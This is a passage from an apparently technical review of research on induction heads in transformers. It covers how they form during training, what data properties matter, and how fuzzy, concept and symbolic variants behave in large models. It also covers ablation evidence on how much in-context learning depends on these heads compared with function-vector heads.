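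A mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests how the distraction works. At the start, the gradient pushes the second layer towards matching identical symbols, but it gives the first layer no useful information about which position to attend to. The first layer starts learning to look one step back only after the second layer has begun to match. The analysis also predicted that the first layer would go through a phase of attending more to positions any odd number of steps back, although only the position one step back is useful. Edelman and colleagues then saw the same pattern in full transformers. That makes the analysis more convincing, although the evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear in those transformers than in the simplified model.

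### Which properties of the data matter

Singh and colleagues found that adding more characters made the circuit's matching step harder to learn without affecting copying, while adding more labels slowed copying without affecting matching. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

In ordinary text, a model can also memorise pairs of tokens instead of using induction heads. If "Alan" is usually followed by "Turing", it can learn that pair and predict "Turing" without looking for an earlier "Alan" in the prompt. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, worked out how much this matters in a simplified transformer. They assumed that the training data would look the same if someone consistently renamed the tokens, apart from a set of fixed pairs such as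 "Alan Turing". They proved that under this symmetry the average gradient can't favour particular tokens. If the weights start as a combination of simple actions, such as "attend to the previous position" or "match identical tokens", they remain such a combination throughout training.

In a model with two layers and one head in each, 28 numbers describe every such combination, and only four grew much during training. Three of these correspond to the previous-token step, matching and copying, the same three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues had found by experiment. The fourth is the strength of the memorised pairs. When Musat and colleagues trained only these four numbers, learning followed nearly the same course as in the unrestricted model.

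The memorised pairs came first, and they reduced the gradient that reached the induction head. Let *f_r* be the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and *f_v* the share of cases in which a common token has an unusual successor, such as "Alan" followed by "Baker". Once memorisation is complete, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks by a factor of about

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

If 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens have unusual successors 20% of the time, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the circuit receives only 28% of the gradient it would otherwise get. If the relevant pair appears *b* times in a long prompt instead of once, the gradient is about *b* times as large. Human text is close to ideal for producing a large gradient because it is full of rare names that recur within a document, but the formula also applies to meaningless tokens.

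The theory leaves out a lot, including MLPs in its main version, and it holds fixed what each head writes. But it helps explain why the same circuit can form in different layers in different models. In a model with three layers of one head each, the circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and found that these determined which version formed, often with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. The version that formed was not always the one with the largest starting weights, because large starting weights for one version could help a second by hindering the third.

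### Induction heads from random vectors

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, removed tokens altogether. Their inputs are lists of random vectors, drawn afresh each time from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The last vector is a noisy, transformed copy of one earlier vector, chosen at random, and the model must predict the vector that came after that earlier one:

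$$e = C\,e_{t_0} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{target} = W\,e_{t_0+1} + \text{noise}$$

C and W are fixed matrices. The matching vector differs from the others only in its similarity to the last vector. Because the vectors are new every time, a model can't memorise pairs or rely on frequencies.

Transformers trained on this task developed a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later one. The scores of both heads stayed near chance during a plateau, then rose close to 1 just as the loss dropped. Gonon and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the context up to 1,024 vectors, and tried two common architectures. Some settings delayed this change or prevented the model from learning the task, but every model that succeeded had strong heads of both kinds. Induction heads can therefore form without human text, or even discrete symbols. Recurrent networks and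 other models without attention did much worse at similar sizes, even with 30 times as many training steps.

The circuit also worked on other data. The researchers froze the internal weights of a trained model, gave it new input and output layers, and trained only those layers on the handwritten-character task. The model reached 90% accuracy with less than a third of the computation that a model trained from scratch needed. This shows that the mechanism doesn't depend on Gaussian inputs, but the new task also required matching and copying, so we can't infer much about language from this result.

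Gonon and colleagues also proved a result about a smaller model, where they supplied the previous-token head and trained only the matching. Under certain conditions, the matching weights keep growing during successful training, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and attention increasingly concentrates on the true match. This may help explain how heads reach the high scores that long contexts require. It can't explain the sudden drop in full models, because the smaller model starts with most of the interacting parts in place.

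### Can meaningless data prepare a model for language?

A model might learn general mechanisms from easily generated artificial data and then apply them to text. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the first step, learning the mechanisms, in two-layer transformers. They pretrained each model on procedural data, the output of a simple program, and then trained it on a separate task. One program repeated a sequence, another removed duplicates, and others produced balanced brackets or the successive states of a cellular automaton.

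One of the later tasks was close to pure induction. The model saw 30 pairs of a marker and a value, followed by one of the markers, and had to return its value. Pretraining on repetition raised accuracy to 99.0%, but only when the researchers kept the attention layers and reset everything else. Keeping the whole pretrained model gave 18.8%, not much better than no pretraining. Evidently the attention layers had learned something reusable, but what the other parts had learned interfered with the new task. Shuffling the weights within each layer removed most of the benefit on this task, so the benefit didn't come merely from the sizes of the weights.

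In a larger study, *Procedural Pretraining*, the same group (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to language. They trained models first on procedural data and then on web text, code or mathematics problems. The best procedural data came from programs that removed duplicates, sorted a sequence, or merged two sequences without duplicates. About 2 million procedural tokens, between 0.1% and 0.3% of the later training data, were enough to improve the models. In other runs, procedurally pretrained models reached the same loss as models without this step, using only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. The benefits persisted in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

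These are large savings for so little data, but induction heads are probably not the main reason for them in natural language. When Jiang and colleagues kept only some of the pretrained layers, the attention layers helped most with pure code, and the MLP layers helped most with natural language. Keeping only the MLP layers cut the web text needed to 42% of the usual amount, a larger saving than keeping the whole model. This is surprising because many researchers think MLP layers store facts, and procedural data contains no facts about the world. Neither study identified the circuits involved, but Jiang and colleagues showed in small models that shuffling the procedural sequences removed the benefit, so it depends on the structure of the sequences and not just their mix of tokens.

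Pure copying also did poorly in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models briefly on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, before training them on web text. The most useful language had many kinds of bracket, each of which had to close, though not necessarily in nested order, as in "([{])}". A 1-billion-parameter model that began with this language reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens in total. A short period of bracket training helped more than the same amount of extra web text, but too much did harm. Starting with random strings made the later loss worse. The copying language, made of strings such as "123123", did not reduce the loss at any duration they tried, although it did improve scores on a grammar test.

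Hu and colleagues propose that a formal language helps if it has the layered dependencies of human grammar and its rules are of a kind that transformers can learn and apply to longer inputs. Their best language meets both conditions, and copying fails the second. This doesn't fully explain the results, because ordinary nested brackets of many kinds also fail the second condition, yet they ranked just behind the best language. Hu and colleagues also found that attention heads from the bracket stage remained important for grammar after the models had learned English. This doesn't contradict the finding about MLP layers, since their method removed only attention heads and so couldn't compare them with MLP layers.

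### Does a model rely on the extra heads?

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to produce induction heads deliberately. They trained models of 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short artificial snippets. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same or reverse order. At the start of training, a snippet came before half the text examples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. They trained comparison models on ordinary text alone, using the same amount of computation.

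In the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier with the snippets than without them. At 1 billion parameters, induction peaked earlier and higher in the model trained only on text, and 12 of its top-scoring heads showed some induction, against 6 in the best snippet model. These measurements don't support Sabry and Belz's summary that the snippets reliably increase induction activity. Reversed snippets produced almost no heads that copy backwards at any size.

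The snippets did little to improve performance. Averages on standard benchmarks were nearly identical, for example 24.3% and 24.2% at the largest size, though real differences may not show up in scores this low. On 19 simple tasks taught through examples in the prompt, such as capitalising a word, the largest text-only model did clearly better than the snippet models. The text-only models also predicted ordinary text better at every size.

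To find out whether the models relied on their induction heads, Sabry and Belz removed the highest-scoring ones in each layer and retested the models on the 19 tasks. The table gives the percentage change in the average score and, in brackets, the change after removing the same number of random heads.

| Training data | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
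| Text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| Same-order snippets | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| Reversed snippets | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| Both kinds | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads in every case, and the damage was greatest in the text-only models. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text makes a few induction heads essential, while the snippets produce redundant ones. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears because the measurements are noisy; removing random heads improved one model by 17%. If we subtract the effect of random removal, the text-only model with 0.5 billion parameters loses 10.4 points, less than the 14.1 points lost by the one with same-order snippets.

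Redundancy would also produce small drops even if the mechanism were important, as Singh and colleagues showed with eight interchangeable heads. It is safer to conclude that a high induction score doesn't measure how much a model depends on a head, and that more training in literal copying doesn't by itself make a better language model.

The snippets also replaced ordinary text, which could account for some of the poorer results. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in some of their runs by adding procedural data to a fixed amount of text. Using the same design with copying snippets would show whether the extra heads are useless or whether the models did worse because they trained on less ordinary text.

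## What do induction heads match and copy in large models?

Large models follow the toy circuit's three steps of recording, matching and copying, and they still use separate circuits for matching and copying. However, they don't always record, match or copy single tokens.

The difference comes from what the residual stream holds when an induction head reads it. In a two-layer attention-only model, it holds little more than token identities. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) omits MLPs because they are neither necessary nor useful for its toy induction task. In a large model, many earlier layers of attention and MLPs may have added features for a word's sound, meaning or position in a list, and an induction head can use any of these.

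### A head that matches rhymes

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a head that matches rhymes. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) found it with a tool that displays what a head attends to across many texts. In one poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not appeared before, so the head can't be matching identical tokens. In the same text, it also does ordinary induction, attending from "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm".

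To see what the head matches, we can write the vector at each position as a sum of features. The attention score then splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\;v_a^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,v_b$$

Here *f_a*(*i*) is how active feature *a* is at position *i*, and *v_a* is the feature's direction. The full sum also has terms for biases and for what the features don't capture. In a literal induction head, the largest term pairs a "this token is X" feature at the current position with a "the previous token is X" feature at the attended position. In the rhyme head, the largest term pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

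The head's output splits into terms in a similar way, and here the largest term is the same as in literal induction. It pairs "this token is a line break" at the attended position with "predict a line break" at the current position. The head therefore makes the model more likely to end the line once the rhyming word is there, but doesn't supply the word itself.

The OV circuit passes the renaming test, but the QK circuit fails it because the match depends on how people pronounce "dream" and "gleam". The recording step is still present, in a changed form. A line break has no sound, so an earlier part of the model must have written the sound of the preceding word into the residual stream at the line break.

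Luger and colleagues also found heads that match antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", words across languages, and the first items of different lists. Most of these rules depend on meaning, but the list rule needs only position, so fuzzy induction can be algorithmic under the working definition.

In Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers do fuzzier kinds of induction. The induction score is a poor measure of fuzzy induction because it counts only attention to tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current token. For the rhyme head, "I'm" would count toward the score but "gleam" would not. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced public displays of more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. Its example is a head in the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata".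 Lin and Chanin found it by ranking the model's 192 heads by induction score, a method that will mostly find literal heads.

### Several matches in one score

A single head can combine literal and fuzzy matches. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A toy induction head would match the second "Aunt" with a record, stored at "Sally", that the previous token was "Aunt". The QK circuits of the relevant heads in Haiku seemed to combine two broader rules, one favouring any name and the other favouring the names of aunts and uncles.

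The researchers tested this by turning down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only in what the QK circuits of selected heads read, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. The model then predicted generic names for an aunt instead of "Sally". To get this effect, the researchers had to change the input to between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, partly because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

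In a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends with "Aunt Mary", Kamath and colleagues found both a literal and a fuzzy match between the final "Mary" and the earlier "Sue". In the literal match, "Mary" features at the end of the prompt match "token after Mary" features on "Sue", as in the toy model. In the fuzzy match, "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the two positions match each other. Both matches add to the same attention score, along with several smaller contributions.

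The recording step also depends on content. Toy previous-token heads attend by position, but in Haiku the attention from "Sally" back to "Aunt" came mostly from "first name" features matching "title before a name" features, which also respond to words like "Mr.". This analysis left out position, so it doesn't show how much position contributes. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports a similar result for a head labelled a "previous token head". Removing a handful of weight components, several of them specific to names, weakened the head's attention from "went" to "John". Some heads that attend to the previous token therefore seem to do so more readily for some words than for others.

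### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Only the matching is fuzzy in the rhyme head. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads whose copying is fuzzy too. They took the term "dual-route" from a theory of reading in which people can either sound out a word or recognise it whole. Patients who can no longer sound out words sometimes misread a word as another with a related meaning, such as "canary" as "parrot".

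Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head copies these one at a time, while a concept induction head carries information about the whole word at once. To distinguish them, the researchers built prompts from a string of random tokens, a word like "waxwing", and then the same string again. They saved each head's output at the last token, where the model is about to predict "w". They then replaced the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, which removed "waxwing", and patched in one head's saved output at the same position.

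A head that carries only the next token should help the model predict "w". One that carries the whole word should also help with "ax", a token later. If *c*₂ is the second token of the word, the concept copying score is the average over many words of

$$P(c_2 \mid \text{head patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt})$$

For the token copying score, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the first one. A head might score well on the concept measure by copying several tokens at a time, so they also measured the effect on the second random token. The largest effects on this second token were at most a third as big as those for real words and names.

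The heads' attention fits this account. When Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, is about to repeat "windowpane", its token induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Its concept induction heads attend to "ane", the word's last token. Other studies had found that models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token.

Feucht and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads of each kind by mean ablation. Each prompt contained a list of ten items and the start of a second list, which the model had to continue with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

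| Task | Concept induction heads removed | Token induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

English words are still copied after either ablation because both routes can copy them. But without its top 32 token induction heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated exactly. It turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b, after a similar ablation, rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that did the same thing.

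Another experiment moved the outputs of the top 80 concept induction heads from one translation prompt to another. The first prompt asked for an Italian translation of the Spanish word for "child", and the second asked for a Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. After the patch, the model gave the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads, which write a representation of the task, instead changed the output language and kept the meaning of the second prompt's word. Concept induction heads therefore copy a word's meaning, which the rest of the model must express in the right language, whereas a toy induction head's output predicts a particular token.

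The weights support the same distinction. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the OV circuits of the top 80 concept induction heads in Llama-2-7b:

$$L = \sum_{h} W_{OV}^{h}$$

They used *L* to transform the model's vectors for individual words, and tested whether Athens − Greece + China came closest to Beijing. Such arithmetic was correct 80% of the time with the transformed vectors and 47% with the original ones. The corresponding sum for token induction heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. These results show what information the OV circuits can extract from a word, but not when the heads use it.

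The two routes partly overlap. Each of the four models that Feucht, Todd and colleagues tested had a few heads that did both jobs, and removing token induction heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9b than in the others. The difference between the two ablations was smaller for single-token words. In OLMo-2-7b, some concept induction heads had copied single tokens earlier in training, so one kind may develop from the other, but this pattern was less clear in Pythia.

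These models also don't follow the pattern of literal heads in early layers and fuzzy heads in middle ones. Their concept induction heads were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, while their token induction heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. The disagreement may come from the models or from the measures, since Luger and colleagues selected heads by attention and Feucht and colleagues selected them by their effect on predictions. There seems to be no general rule yet about which type of head comes first.

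### Choosing among earlier occurrences

Matching can also become more complex without depending on meaning. In a long text, "the" has many different successors, and an ideal toy induction head would attend to all of them equally. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested whether heads in large models can select the right successor.

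For example, suppose the three chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" are repeated many times in random order. The token "c" is followed by "a" in the second chunk and by "b" in the third, so the model must use the tokens before "c" to predict the next token. The actual sequences used four chunks of eight random tokens each. In a harder version, the chunks themselves came in repeating orders.

Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt alone. Some of their induction heads, which Saanum and colleagues call static, attended to successors from any chunk and were mostly in early layers. Adaptive induction heads, in later layers, came to favour successors from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on. When the researchers zeroed all the induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance and the largest did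 much worse than before. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference.

The adaptive heads appear to depend on what Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads. One of these, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attends to the previous token. When it was removed, an induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. In the toy circuit, removing the previous-token head would disable induction altogether.

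This makes sense if earlier heads have already passed information forward. By layer 13, the residual stream at the previous position can hold a record of several tokens before it, so a head that attends only to that position can pass on a longer history. Other heads presumably supply the simple record of the previous token, since ordinary induction continued without this head.

Saanum and colleagues identified context-matching heads by training probes (simple classifiers) on the heads' outputs to tell whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. For some heads, the probes were right more than 90% of the time. This task takes less information than identifying the chunk, so the probes are only indirect evidence for the proposed mechanism. The ablations are stronger evidence, because removing all the heads with high probe scores reduced both the models' accuracy and their induction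 heads' preference for the right chunk. Four models from other families gave similar results.

The rule for these sequences is something like "copy what followed this token when it last appeared in the same context". The rule passes the renaming test because the tokens are arbitrary and "same context" means the same tokens in the same order.

In ordinary text, it is harder to tell what a head is matching. One test prompt mentions seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then returns to the Alamo and ends with "San". An adaptive head favoured "Antonio", while a static head divided its attention about equally between the two cities. "Alamo" appears near both the earlier "San Antonio" and the final "San", so matching tokens could be enough to favour "Antonio". Another prompt names Stephen Hawking and Stephen King and then expresses a wish to read fiction,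 so choosing the right Stephen requires knowing what each of them wrote. The adaptive heads favoured the right answer on average across 32 prompts like these, so they can probably use meaning as well as matching tokens.

Longer literal matches account for some of this selectivity. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) identifies some induction heads that specialise in matching long runs of tokens and others that match short ones. But literal matches can't explain all of it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined which earlier occurrence of a token a language model's copying heads choose when the model reads novels. In about a tenth of cases, the heads chose correctly and a comparison rule chose a different occurrence. In these cases, the heads' choice usually shared no preceding token with the current position and was usually not the most recent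 occurrence.

### Matching roles

A model can also match the roles that tokens play in a pattern. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models two examples of a pattern made of random tokens, followed by an unfinished third:

- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, …

The answer is "ks", because each example has the form ABA. Other prompts had the form ABB, for which the answer would be "ixe". Literal induction can't solve this, since nothing has followed "ixe" before. Llama-3.1 70B gave the right answer 95% of the time, and Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

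1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, attend from the third item of an example to the earlier item that is the same. They copy that item's place in the example and mostly leave out its identity. The third item thereby gets a label that amounts to "same as the first", or A.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the third items of the finished examples. They use the labels there to predict that the next item will also be an A.
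3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, attend to the item that has the role of A in the unfinished example, and copy it. This gives "ks".

The main test was a form of activation patching that separates roles from tokens. One prompt follows the ABA pattern and ends with "ks ixe". The other follows the ABB pattern with each pair of tokens swapped, so its first example is "ilege iac iac" and it ends with "ixe ks". The right answer to both is "ks". If a head writes a token, patching its output from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer as "ks". If it writes a role, the patch carries over the role B and should change the answer to the first prompt's B, "ixe", which is wrong in both original prompts. Patching heads in early and middle layers pushed the model towards "ixe", as the proposal predicts.

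Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model for the same effect. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from literal ones, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the scores for the two. (They were largely the same as the function-vector heads, with a correlation of 0.82.)

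The rule passes the renaming test, since it uses only sameness and position. But the mechanism is not perfectly abstract, as Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still held some information about the particular tokens. Across 13 models, the evidence for the three stages was strong in the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families and equivocal in GPT-2.

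In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced the same three stages in three model families as the number of examples in the prompt grew. The circuit was working before the models became accurate. Patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy on single-example prompts from 17% to 88%. Patches from the induction stage worked even between prompts with no tokens in common, which is good evidence that this stage carries roles.

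### Does a toy model learn the same stages?

*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and complete it correctly. Li and Webb (2026) compared the mechanisms directly in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained a transformer with the GPT-2 small architecture from scratch on only ABA and ABB patterns, with one complete example in each prompt.

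The model developed three symbol abstraction heads in its first layer. As in the large models, they attended from the third item to the earlier identical one, and their outputs depended much more on the pattern than on the tokens. But Li and Webb found no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the model kept the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces at the last position. Over the following layers, it either rotated these subspaces or left them unchanged, depending on the pattern, so that the right token ended up in the subspace the output layer reads. The evidence for the rotation comes from the geometry of the activations and from probes, so it is weaker than the patching evidence for the abstraction heads.

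To measure how much a model relied on an abstract representation of the pattern, Li and Webb took the average difference between its activations for ABA and ABB at the third item. They added this difference to the activations on new prompts and counted how often the answer flipped to the one the other pattern would give. The flip rate was 0% in models trained with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%. The 100-token model with the 5% flip rate could still solve new problems of the same kind, so correct answers alone did not show which method a model used.

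A network made only of MLP layers, with no attention heads, also reached a flip rate of 100%. A high flip rate can therefore show that a model represents the pattern separately from the tokens, but not that two models share a circuit. Li and Webb suggest that small models might develop the two missing stages if they were trained on more varied rules, with more uncertainty about which rule applied, but they have not tested this.

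## How much of in-context learning depends on induction heads?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. Their hypothesis covers fuzzy induction as well as literal copying. To make it plausible, they described heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random tokens but also did more abstract tasks. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From the final colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind. These examples illustrate what induction heads can do, but they don't measure how much in-context learning depends on them.

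Olsson and colleagues tested how much in-context learning depends on induction heads by removing heads one at a time, in more than 50,000 ablations, and recording how much less the model's loss fell between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In small attention-only models, almost all of the fall in loss came from induction heads. This result is easy to interpret because the logits in such a model are close to a sum of the heads' contributions and a term that depends only on the current token, so anything the model learns from earlier text has to come through the heads.

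Ablations of small models with MLPs gave similar results, but the researchers considered them only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, because removing a head can disturb neurons that take its output as input, even if the head carried nothing important. They did no ablations on their full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, because a full set would have required too much computation. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. For example, induction heads and in-context learning appeared together during training.

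### Two meanings of in-context learning

Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They usually measure it by few-shot accuracy, the share of new cases the model gets right after seeing the examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt suggest calling Olsson and colleagues' measure the "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy.

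Earlier evidence had suggested that the two measures differ. Few-shot ability improves as models grow, but the token-loss difference does not. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, long before the 50th. They also found that removing most heads other than induction heads increased the token-loss difference. They attributed this to the model becoming worse at ordinary prediction, which left it more to gain from context. A worse model can therefore score higher on this measure.

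The few-shot tasks also differ in whether the prompt contains the answer. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt, so a head that copies earlier tokens can't supply it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, call such tasks abstractive, and tasks whose answer is in the prompt extractive. Induction heads have an obvious use only in extractive tasks.

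### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran some of the missing ablations. They scored every head in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B for prefix matching, then ablated the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama) by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

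Their main tasks used meaningless labels, so the models had to rely on the prompt. In one, four letters were labeled "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "Q A Q A", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". The table gives percent accuracy after ten examples. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Model and task | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
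|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, words | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, words | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The largest drop from removing 1% of heads was 31.6 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives as "up to ~32%". Removing 3% lowered Llama's accuracy on letters by 39.8 points, to little better than guessing. InternLM2 lost much less on both tasks.

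Crosbie and Shutova also tested standard language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On movie-review sentiment, removing the induction heads eliminated the benefit. On hate speech detection, there was no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

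In a more targeted test on the abstract tasks, the researchers blocked only part of the heads' attention. A token could no longer attend to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the same token, so the last colon could not attend to the labels after earlier colons. On the letter task, blocking this pattern in 1% of Llama's heads reduced accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. The heads evidently need to attend to the earlier labels, but this doesn't establish that they copy them. Blocking the pattern would also impair a head that used the labels to identify the task.

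*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a related distinction between heads that recognise which labels a task uses and heads that move the prediction towards the right label. It places induction heads in the first group. Crosbie and Shutova's results do not fit this grouping well. They compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so losing the ability to recognise which labels were possible would not by itself have lowered a model's accuracy.

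### Heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues had already found heads that seem to represent the task itself. They began with prompts of ten examples, such as words paired with their antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last token over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed any consistent task, and patched in one head's average output. If $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, *y* the right answer and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ the average output of head *h* on task *t*, the head's effect is

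$$P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

The average comes from many different words, so it can't carry the answer to any one question. A head with a large effect must supply something about the task. Averaging the effect over tasks gives the function-vector score, and the highest-scoring heads are function-vector heads. Their average outputs on a task add up to that task's function vector:

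$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues built the vector from just ten heads. When they added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with no examples, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, with 100 heads, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

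Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but some don't do induction on repeated random tokens. This similarity makes ablations hard to interpret, because a group of heads chosen for induction may include some that also carry information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt tried to separate induction heads from function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, so removing a larger share of the top induction heads would soon remove function-vector heads too.

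They therefore ran each ablation twice, removing between 1% and 20% of heads and measuring few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads. In the first version, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but less than removing function-vector heads. In the second version, they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. Removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy severely. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

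Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with earlier work to that work's choice of measure, its small models and its failure to account for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Only the last can apply to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models of 8 and 20 billion parameters. The tasks probably matter too. Every label in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks appeared in the prompt, while many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translation, required an answer that was not in the prompt. The overlap may also have affected Sabry and Belz's results, because they did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations.

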